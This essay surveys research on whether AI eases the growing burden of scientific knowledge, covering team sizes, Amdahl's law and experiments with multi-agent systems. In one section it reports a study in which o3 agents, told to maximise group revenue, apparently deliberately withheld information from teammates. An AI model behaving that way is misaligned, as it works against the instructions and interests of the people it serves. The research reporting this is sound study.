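Jones thinks AI may well escape the limits he described in people. In the talk he compares research to an endless hallway of closed doors, any of which might hide a discovery. A human researcher knows one stretch of the hallway. A 2025 study by Hill and colleagues, which Jones cites, found that papers do worse the further their authors have moved from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model is trained on text about every stretch, so it might be able to combine ideas from distant fields without the penalty. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) also suggests that AI could overcome human creative limits by pooling wide-ranging knowledge.

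Jones pointed out in April 2026 that the most powerful AI discovery tools so far had been specialised systems. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME has proposed about ten times as many new materials as the known stable materials it learned from. General language models can discuss any subject, but Jones noted that they still made mistakes that were hard to catch.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, are mainly interested in how AI could find useful combinations of existing ideas, but they also consider how it could help people reach more of what is already known, which would ease the burden of knowledge. In their model, if the world's stock of knowledge is A, one researcher can reach

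A^φ,

where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, she can reach 10 of the first 100 pieces of knowledge, but only 100 of the first 10,000, so her share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. "Reach" includes what she can look up as well as what she remembers, so a better search tool raises φ even if she learns nothing more.

In the simplest version of their model, this exponent is also the φ of the research production function, so better search speeds up long-run growth. With a λ of 0.5 and 4 percent more researchers each year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise knowledge growth from 4 to 5 percent a year. But estimates that assume a λ near 1 imply a negative φ, which this model cannot produce. If those estimates are right, something besides limited access is making ideas harder to find, and search tools would solve only part of the problem.

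Copies of an AI model also share the same gaps in knowledge, a drawback that the simple extension of Jones's model leaves out. Two people who each know 70 percent of an area may together know all of it, because they studied different things, but ten copies of a model that knows 70 percent all lack the same 30 percent. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl allow for this in a version of their model with teams, in which members whose knowledge overlaps completely discover no more together than one would alone. More copies supply more labour, but filling the gaps requires a different model, a tool, further training or a person.

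### Knowledge that training misses

Some of what a model lacks may never have been written down. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl note that access to knowledge depends on how much of it is written down. Laboratories rely partly on skills that nobody has recorded. In *AI in Science* (2026), they quote the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that people using microscopes learn through practice to tell the real structure of a specimen from marks left by its preparation or by the instrument. A model could read every manual on microscopy and still lack this skill.

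Patel would reply that only the first AI worker to acquire hands-on skill would find it a problem. He imagines copying the AI equivalents of the best engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge, and even copying whole teams that have worked well together. This would be an advantage over human experts, whose skill is lost when they retire. But the first AI worker would still have to practice, and in much of biology that means handling cells, which grow no faster for an AI than for a student.

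Models also lack whatever researchers discovered after their training data ended. A copy can read a new paper, but what it learns doesn't automatically reach the other copies. If a thousand copies each need 200 recent papers, they have to do 200,000 readings, just as a thousand people would, though each reading may take very little compute.

Developers can avoid the repetition by training a new version on the newer papers. Patel expects future firms to go further, with a central model that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what they have learned. People can't copy a colleague's memories into their own brains. Patel's proposal, which he describes as something future systems might do, depends on merging what many copies have learned without losing or corrupting it.

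Scientists who let AI do their reading may miss things for another reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and the human brain recombines it into new ideas. This saves effort, but the condensed version may leave out a detail that later proves valuable. In the model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but in between there can be a trap in which faster progress in AI slows innovation. The trap is a theoretical possibility, and would presumably matter less to researchers who still read the most important papers in full.

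### Why agents might still specialise

A model that has learned every field can still take in only a limited amount of text at one time, known as its context window, and a project's own data, code and notes have to fit inside it. If a project has two million words of material and one agent can handle 500,000, each agent covers a quarter of the project. The formula 1/b then gives a team of four, as it would for people who had each mastered a quarter of the field. Fewer agents would be needed if they searched or summarised the material, but they might overlook something.

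This sort of specialisation is much easier to undo than a human career. An agent that has been reading the project's code can switch to its chemistry as soon as someone loads different files. Specialisation through instructions and tools is also easy to undo. In an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent writing a paper could ask a helper agent to referee it. The helper received only the finished paper, a conference's review form and instructions to judge the paper as a qualified referee would. An agent's notes may take longer to accumulate, but another agent can copy them in seconds.

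Patel expects some lasting specialisation too, because a broad model costs more to run. In his view, all the generally known facts might fit in fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), under 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model. Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to need many more. Firms might therefore use smaller models that each keep a few of the large model's skills. An AI plumber would know a good deal of physics but couldn't do a physicist's job, so a project that needed both plumbing and physics would need two workers. Specialising would save computing power rather than years of study, so teams might shrink if computing became cheaper, even as knowledge kept growing.

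### Scientists who work with AI

So far, AI has mostly helped human specialists, who bring their own burden of knowledge with them. Jones expects their teams to shrink. The Wright brothers could design an aircraft between them, he says, but designing and making a modern jet engine takes thirty different PhD disciplines. AI can fill some of the gaps that researchers now recruit colleagues to fill, while working all night and wanting no credit. He already gives it tasks that he might once have given a research assistant. (Someone had told him that team sizes were now falling, but he called this hearsay.)

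The largest study of the question finds that papers using AI have smaller teams. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, based on titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957. They classed scientists who had led a research project as established and the rest as junior.

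| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

Junior scientists account for about two thirds of the difference, as one would expect if AI had taken over work that students and assistants used to do, such as sorting images or cleaning data. It is less clear that AI has replaced experts from other fields, which the burden of knowledge would predict. A study would need to compare the members' specialisms, as well as their number and seniority, to test this.

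The kind of project may explain much of the gap. Hao and colleagues find that scientists use AI most where data are abundant, and a team that analyses existing data does not need people to collect samples. Most of the evidence also comes from older machine learning methods, which classify data or make predictions and were not trained on text about other fields. Hao and colleagues call their results for the latest generative AI preliminary. The increase in solo papers after ChatGPT appeared is more relevant to language models, but it also does not show whether AI replaced experts or assistants.

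Junior scientists who used AI first led a project after an estimated 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for the others. They may have led sooner because they had less to learn, which would be a direct sign of a lighter burden. Smaller teams could also explain the difference, since each team needs a leader and fewer people compete for the role. Ambitious students, who might have led sooner anyway, may also have taken up AI earlier.

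Better tools could even make larger teams more worthwhile. In the 2019 model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, a team makes discoveries by searching through combinations of the ideas its members know. Ten ideas can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. The number of discoveries is proportional to

(combinations^θ − 1) / θ,

where θ (theta) measures how well the team can search. If θ is close to zero, two teams that know ten different ideas each discover just as much apart as together. If an AI tool raises θ to 0.1, each team makes 10 discoveries alone, but a merged team makes 30. The tool is more useful to people who pool their knowledge, because it has more to search. They expect this advantage to fade as knowledge grows and the number of combinations overwhelms the tool, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the merged team.

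A specialist who relies on AI for another field also has to know whether its answers are right. Jones warns that errors are hardest to catch outside one's own expertise, and that a test score of 98 percent may not be good enough for research. If a project depends on 50 separate answers and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36 percent. The specialist may therefore still want a colleague from the other field to check the answers, though this would perhaps take an afternoon rather than a year of joint work.

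Judgment may also be hard to get from AI. In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test and testing it. They think AI has helped most with design, where there is plenty of data to learn from. They assume that for roughly the next ten years people will still have to decide which questions and explanations are worth pursuing when data are scarce, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgment. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) suggests for similar reasons that experienced, highly skilled researchers may get the most from AI, in which case a beginner with a language model isn't yet a substitute for a team of experts.

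### Agents that replace the team

Replacing the whole team requires AI to do every part of the work, including the parts for which wide knowledge is little help. Jones argues that the tasks in a research project combine roughly like a harmonic average, so the slow ones hold back the rest. If AI did a share s of the tasks perfectly, instantly and for free, and the other tasks went no faster, progress would speed up by a factor of

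1 / (1 − s).

Research would go twice as fast if AI took over half the tasks, and ten times as fast if AI took over 90 percent. In cancer research, a worker who knew all of biology would still have to wait for experiments. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as computer science, where the whole job takes place on a computer.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents in one such field, machine learning. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data tables have changed in ways that could mislead a model. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for the computers that ran its experiments. It could search the web, but the papers' findings weren't public yet. The researchers who wrote the papers then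 graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Humans might divide those jobs among several people. The human researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but they scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

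Missing expertise doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents had reasonable ideas but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so money for extra helpers wasn't the constraint either. A colleague from another discipline might have added little, but an experienced supervisor could have told them to go back and test the first idea properly.

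However, knowing when to give up on an idea may be something people learn through years of practice and rarely write down. If so, the agents did lack knowledge that human researchers have to acquire, and better training might supply it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures came from poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting stuck on one approach.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions their own way, and they knew that AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Both questions were in machine learning, which has a large literature for today's models to draw on. Neither tested whether one system could replace specialists in the thirty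 disciplines that go into a jet engine.

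## How results change as AI agents are added to a team

A company might put several AI agents on one project to finish it sooner or to have them check one another's work, even if one model knew every relevant field. How much each extra agent adds depends partly on which losses in human teams also occur among agents.

### Losses with a counterpart among agents

Teams of agents have to communicate, as human teams do, and every message takes computing power to write and again to read. Developers measure this use in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A message also takes up space in the recipient's context window, which leaves less room for the work itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that teams also lose information when they communicate. A single agent can see everything it has done so far, but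 the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, and may leave out a detail that another agent needs.

Agents can also interfere with one another's work. Two agents that edit the same file at once may overwrite each other's changes. An agent that needs another's result has to wait for it, and if the result is wrong, everything that depends on it may be wrong too. These losses come from dividing work whose parts are connected, so they can occur among agents as well as people.

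Slacking and rivalry over credit are less certain to carry over to AI agents. People slack partly because effort is tiring, and they compete for credit because their careers depend on it. An agent doesn't get tired or have a career, so any claim that teams of agents suffer from either problem would need direct evidence.

### Amdahl's law

Waiting limits a team even if its members communicate perfectly. Computer engineers describe the limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a job takes one worker a day, and that a team can do a share p of it in parallel but has to do the rest in order. With n workers, the parallel part takes p/n of a day and the rest still takes 1 − p. The team is therefore faster than one worker by a factor of

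S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

| Share of the job that can run in parallel (p) | 5 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, if only a fifth of the job can run in parallel, the first five agents provide most of the possible speedup, and the next 995 add little. The law leaves out communication and assumes that the agents share the parallel work evenly, so real teams should do somewhat worse.

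*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. The agents did small programming jobs of 20 subtasks each, such as writing a library of mathematical functions or analysing simulated data. In the most parallel version of a job, 18 subtasks were independent (p = 0.9). In the mixed version, ten formed a chain that the agents had to complete in order (p = 0.5), and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another (p = 0.2). Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

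When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained most on the parallel jobs and very little on the serial ones, as the law predicts. On the parallel jobs, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of the theoretical limit, but teams running on the other two models did.

When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median run was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned subtasks. Waiting alone can't explain a figure below 1, because under Amdahl's law an idle worker doesn't slow the others down. These agents interfered with one another's work by editing files at the same time, rewriting finished work, and starting subtasks before the earlier ones were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19, against 4 with assigned subtasks. Larger teams also sent more messages, and self-organised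 agents spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

Letting agents choose their own work did have one advantage: fast agents could take over from slow ones. With fixed assignments, the slowest agent typically finished a round 2.6 seconds later than the average, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organised teams.

Mieczkowski and colleagues did not hold total computation equal, so some of the larger teams' speed came from using more of it. On serial jobs with assigned subtasks, teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not. A company in a hurry might accept a large increase in cost for a fourfold gain in speed, but probably not for a 13 percent gain.

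### Teams with the same budget

Researchers can tell whether a team uses computation better than one agent does only if they give both the same amount. Kim and colleagues tried to do this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. The strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between the other agents. The table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the reported percentage changes.

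| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
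| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Adding agents has a large benefit only in financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's filings while others looked at the news and at its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from raw materials, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used up its budget on messages about this three-step job.

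Independent teams did worst in five of the six tasks, but this is a harsh test of working separately. The system didn't take even a simple vote on the agents' answers, which might have helped. Checking seemed to stop some errors from spreading. Agents in independent teams left out facts they needed from earlier steps in 24 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent in centralised teams.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. Teams failed a share of tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as a single agent did.

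The budgets may not have been equal, either. According to the paper, every system had the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. But centralised teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, against 46.6 percent for single agents, and had fewer than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Both results can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams had an advantage and still succeeded slightly less often.

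A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny, only a few thousand words, so four agents who share it equally have perhaps two pages each for all their reasoning and messages. A research project could use thousands of times as much. Messages might then take up a much smaller share of the total, or a larger one if the agents kept discovering things that changed one another's plans.

The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule predicted correctly for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task that Kim and colleagues used to check it. But the statistical effect behind it, that adding agents helps less when a single agent does better, weakens once they correct for the number of effects tested and the small number of tasks, and they call it a directional pattern. Even if the rule holds, teams could still be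 useful as models improve, because people also give better models harder tasks, on which one agent may again fail more often than it succeeds.

### Copies that give the same answers

Copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote removes many errors when ten people make them independently, but if ten copies of a model misread a question in the same way, they will outvote a teammate who read it correctly.

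Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a formula for how much independent evidence such a team provides. Its name comes from Ringelmann's rope-pullers, although the cause here is agreement between the agents. For a team of N agents,

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how strongly any two agents agree. If ρ is 0, thirty agents provide as much evidence as thirty independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as one.

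Agreement may change as the team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna set

ρ = c × N^(−β).

The first parameter, c, sets the level of agreement. The second, β, measures how fast agreement falls as agents join, and is unrelated to the β in Jones's model of education. If β is 0, agreement stays the same at every size, and the effective team cannot exceed 1/c. If c is also 0.5, a thousand agents would be worth no more than two. If β is 0.25, the effective team keeps growing, but doubling it takes about sixteen times as many agents once the team is large. The effective team grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β is 1 or more.

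The formula was fitted to results from teams of up to 30 agents, mostly running small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The agents answered difficult questions in three rounds. In some runs they debated, reading one another's answers before revising their own, and in others each agent reread only its own answer. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B, except in the last row, which uses the values for a mixture of three models.

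| Questions and method | c | β | Effective size, 5 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, debate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, rereading own answer | 0.34 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics, debate among three models | 0.35 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Debate made the agents more alike on the mathematics questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they were already alike before they had read anything from one another, with a c of 0.93. Preventing copies from communicating therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers. Mixing models from three developers raised the ceiling on every set of questions, but the ceiling stayed below three.

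Most of the gain from debate seems to come from rereading. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from about 10 percent to 28 percent when agents reread their own answers, and to 26 percent when they debated. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions produced about the same effective team size as rereading. Agents may therefore benefit from a second look at a problem without learning anything from other agents. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens for each effective agent.

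Effective team size is a poor measure of quality, though. Thirty agents that all give the correct answer have an effective size of 1, since their answers don't differ. When the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one, c rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this increase may be due to more correct answers, since agents that are right more often would also agree more often.

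The formula also describes agents that all answer the same question. If thirty agents instead each analyse a different dataset, they can do thirty times as much work even if they think exactly alike. Correlated errors would matter in another way, because the same misunderstanding could spoil all thirty analyses and colleagues would probably not notice it.

### Looking for the best team size

Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine for only two models. Teams running the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. Teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents when the agents debated, and gained less and less beyond five when they had a coordinator. Kim and colleagues also warn that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four, which is hard to reconcile with a best size of seven.

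Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also report a peak in accuracy. They had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing an exam question, with each copy reading everything the others had written. When the copies ran on small models, accuracy fell as the team grew. With two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, it usually rose and then fell.

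Long discussions might confuse a model however many agents take part. To rule this out, Li and colleagues padded the shorter discussions with neutral text so that all were equally long. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B in abstract algebra still rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. But each score comes from only 51 answers (17 questions asked three times), so the drop from 37 correct answers with four agents to 33 with eight could easily be chance.

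The padding equalised the length of the text but not the total computation, which grows roughly with the square of team size in this set-up. Eight agents therefore used far more computation than four without getting better results. A single agent reasoning step by step matched or beat the best of these teams in abstract algebra, and did much better on hard competition problems. Li and colleagues think that passing an argument from agent to agent splits it into pieces that no agent recombines. More structured debates did better in their tests, but also got worse beyond a certain size.

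*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) covers the largest range of team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents. The agents ran on the model Kimi K2 and built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight, which the paper calls the empirical optimum.

The optimum refers only to tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising with team size, so each additional agent made the application more expensive to build. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000 between them, tokens per agent would halve, but the job would cost four times as much. Wu, Liang and Hu acknowledge that the measure also ignores the application's quality and how long the team took to build it.

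They then tried one of Brooks's remedies, a "surgical team" in which a coordinator passes work to specialists who seldom talk to one another directly. The number of links between agents then grows in proportion to team size instead of with its square. Using an older model, moonshot-v1-8k, they compared such teams with two existing systems on five applications:

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
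|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
| MetaGPT, an earlier system of specialised agents | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| Surgical team, second comparison | 86% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code, a coding tool working as a single agent | 82% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |

The surgical team did far better than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show that its structure was better. The comparison with Claude Code is fairer, because both used about the same number of tokens. It suggests that a well-organised team can roughly match a single agent on token use and quality, though five applications are too few to conclude much from a gap of four percentage points. The team was also slower, mostly because one application took it more than twice as long.

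### Whether agents slack or withhold help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) looked for failures of cooperation among AI agents that lost nothing by helping one another. Ten agents each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each needed four particular pieces to complete a task. They could request pieces from one another, and an agent that sent one kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task immediately.

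The researchers tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. Teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as the simple program, and those on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, but the more capable o3 reached only 17 percent.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so its agents knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15 percent. The researchers conclude that o3's agents were withholding information, and their analysis of the agents' private reasoning points to deliberate choices more than misunderstanding.

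The result for o3-mini makes me less sure. Its agents answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary runs, but performance fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made the requests for them. The agents may have begun withholding information, or they may have failed to keep up with the many automatic requests.

Some of the withholding could still be rivalry. The game recorded each agent's revenue separately, and agents could see how the others were doing. Small payments for sharing improved cooperation in the models that had withheld information, and hiding other agents' progress helped some models and hurt others. If rivalry among agents comes from such details, developers can remove it by changing the instructions or the scoring, which is much easier than changing how universities promote people. Every team had ten agents, so the experiment didn't test whether larger teams withhold more.

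The evidence that agents slack off is weaker. Li and colleagues describe another 2026 paper, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, in which agents went along with the group's answer even when their own reasoning had reached the correct one. The group loses a member's contribution, much as it does when people shout less loudly in a group, but the agents seem to be conforming rather than saving effort. Rewarding each agent for its own work might therefore not help, but it might help to have each one commit to an answer before seeing the others'.

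### Larger and longer projects

Software developers nevertheless run far more agents than most of these experiments did. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, reported in July 2026 that about 50 parallel workflows had ported it in 11 days. Porting suits parallel work unusually well because the old program defines what each part of the new one should do, so agents can translate separate files with less need to consult one another. But one project can't show how long ten workflows would have taken, so it is weak evidence of what the other forty added.

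Human review may become the limit on such projects, as He and co-authors argued in the same month. Suppose one agent needs 90 hours to write a program and a person then needs 10 hours to check it. The job takes 100 hours with one agent, 11.8 with 50 agents that divide the writing perfectly, and 10.1 with a thousand. This is Amdahl's law with a p of 0.9, where the human review is the serial part. More reviewers would help, but each would check only part of the program, and they could miss faults in how the parts fit together.

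Li and colleagues also cite an earlier system that connected hundreds or thousands of agents, each receiving only the results it needed from its neighbours. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly before levelling off. Teams can apparently grow very large without performance collapsing if most agents never communicate directly, though the last few hundred may add little.

Nearly all the controlled tests use tasks that last minutes, such as answering an exam question or writing a web application of a few hundred lines. A research project lasts long enough for agents to learn from their earlier work. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, using long sequences of coding, research and database tasks. Their agents recorded past tasks, methods that had worked, and which agents were good at what. Smaller teams sometimes outperformed larger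 ones over the whole sequence when their memory let them reuse more of this experience. Agents that each keep their own records have to pass on what they learn to the others, while a shared store becomes harder to search as more agents write to it.

The weaknesses that matter may also change over time. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped their better ideas after small tests. Fifty such agents might finish the tests sooner, or they might try fifty ideas and abandon them all. None of these experiments gave one, five and fifty agents the same research question and total budget.

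## Whether large groups of AI workers would open new directions

In most experiments with teams of agents, the researchers set a task and measured how well the agents did it. A company that ran thousands of agents as researchers might also let them choose what to work on, and they could all choose much the same thing. Large human teams may disrupt science less than small ones, although some researchers dispute this. The proposed causes are fear of failure, a preference for recent and popular work, and pressure to agree, and each could be weaker or stronger among agents. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same ideas, which is much less of a problem in human teams.

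### Cheap failures

Agents have no careers to lose, so a failed project costs their owner only computing time and the price of any experiments. They could therefore pursue ideas that would be too risky for a doctoral student. If 100 unpopular ideas each have a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

But the people who pay for the agents still have limited budgets and reputations to protect, so they may prefer safe projects. Agents can also be cautious when they have nothing to lose. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped their ambitious ideas after small, weak tests.

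The calculation also assumes 100 different ideas. If the agents propose only five ideas, 20 times each, and an idea that fails once always fails, the chance of a success is about 5 percent.

### Popular topics and plentiful data

Language models learn from existing text, and more has been written about popular subjects. Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, built a team of agents modelled on real scientists and warn that such systems may favour established fields. Literature search could add to the problem, because agents that all look for the most-cited papers will find the same ones. But developers can tell agents to look elsewhere. In *Nova* (2024), a model planned each search to find papers that would widen its current set of ideas, and produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as it did without planning.

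The largest study of AI and the range of scientific topics concerns human scientists who used AI. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of the space a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less than papers that did not. The gap appeared in all six sciences they studied and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. This suggests that many researchers worked on the same popular subject without building on each other's results.

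Hao and colleagues found that the use of AI in a topic was related to the amount of available data but had almost no relation to the topic's earlier impact or funding priority, so popularity itself doesn't seem to explain where AI is used. Agents that only analyse existing data would presumably have the same bias toward topics with more data, while agents that could run laboratory experiments might have less of it.

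The 4.63 percent figure also doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and adding them narrows science only if researchers abandon other topics. Most of these papers used older machine learning methods, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) is more relevant to the question because its agents proposed the ideas. It compares ideas from five agent systems and five language models with human papers from the same research areas. The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less varied (0.554 against 0.599 on the paper's measure of breadth). Ideas from one system, Co-Scientist, also moved about 20 percent less far from earlier work than human follow-up papers did. Part of that gap may arise because the published papers, unlike the new proposals, had months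 or years to drift from their starting points.

### Agreement and deference

AI agents often defer to one another, even though they have no career incentive to do so. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had small groups of agents discuss a topic in AI research and write a proposal. They ran each arrangement 50 times on each of 20 topics, mostly with the model DeepSeek-V3. They estimated the number of different ideas in each set of 50 proposals using the Vendi score, which counts near-duplicates as little more than one idea.

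Groups of three equals scored 3.1 on the average topic, and groups with a leader scored 2.3. In about 61 percent of the sessions with a leader, agents began replies with phrases such as "Building on", and in fewer than 1 percent of those sessions did any reply begin with disagreement. But when Chen and colleagues pooled the proposals from all 20 topics, groups with a leader scored higher than groups of equals (6.9 against 5.6). The score for each topic is more relevant to a company that puts many groups on one problem.

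Repeated revision can also tie agents to their first idea. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, traced the sources of one proposal's methods, tasks and other components over three rounds. The share from the previous version rose from 12 percent in the first round to 78 percent in the third, while the share from newly retrieved papers fell from 18 percent to 5 percent. This looks like developmental work on a small scale, but it is only one example, and human researchers also change less of a plan as they refine it.

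An obvious remedy is to have agents write down their own ideas before they see anyone else's. Chen and colleagues recommend this, but their own tests give it mixed support:

- DeepSeek-V3 agents told to act as senior researchers produced less varied proposals when they began by writing separately than when they shared everything from the start (2.7 against 3.1). This happened on all 20 topics.
- When the same model's agents acted as first-year doctoral students, writing separately made no clear difference.
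- With GPT-5.1, groups that began separately scored 2.5. That was better than an ordinary discussion (1.7) but worse than one in which every agent saw the full history (2.8).

All these groups went on to discuss their ideas, so the discussion may have undone any benefit of starting apart.

### Copies that have the same ideas

Keeping groups apart doesn't guarantee variety either. The 50 groups of equals never communicated with one another, yet their 50 proposals on a topic had a score of only about 3. (This isn't a literal count of ideas, because proposals on the same topic share vocabulary and so look alike to the software.)

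In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 ideas for each topic. Only about 200 were not duplicates, and each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas. Yet experts who did not know where the ideas came from rated the system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that both results can be true, because a score for one idea does not measure how often the system repeats it. The survey also describes a 2025 study in which ideas that had seemed highly novel as proposals did not hold up once someone carried them out.

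Models from different companies also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

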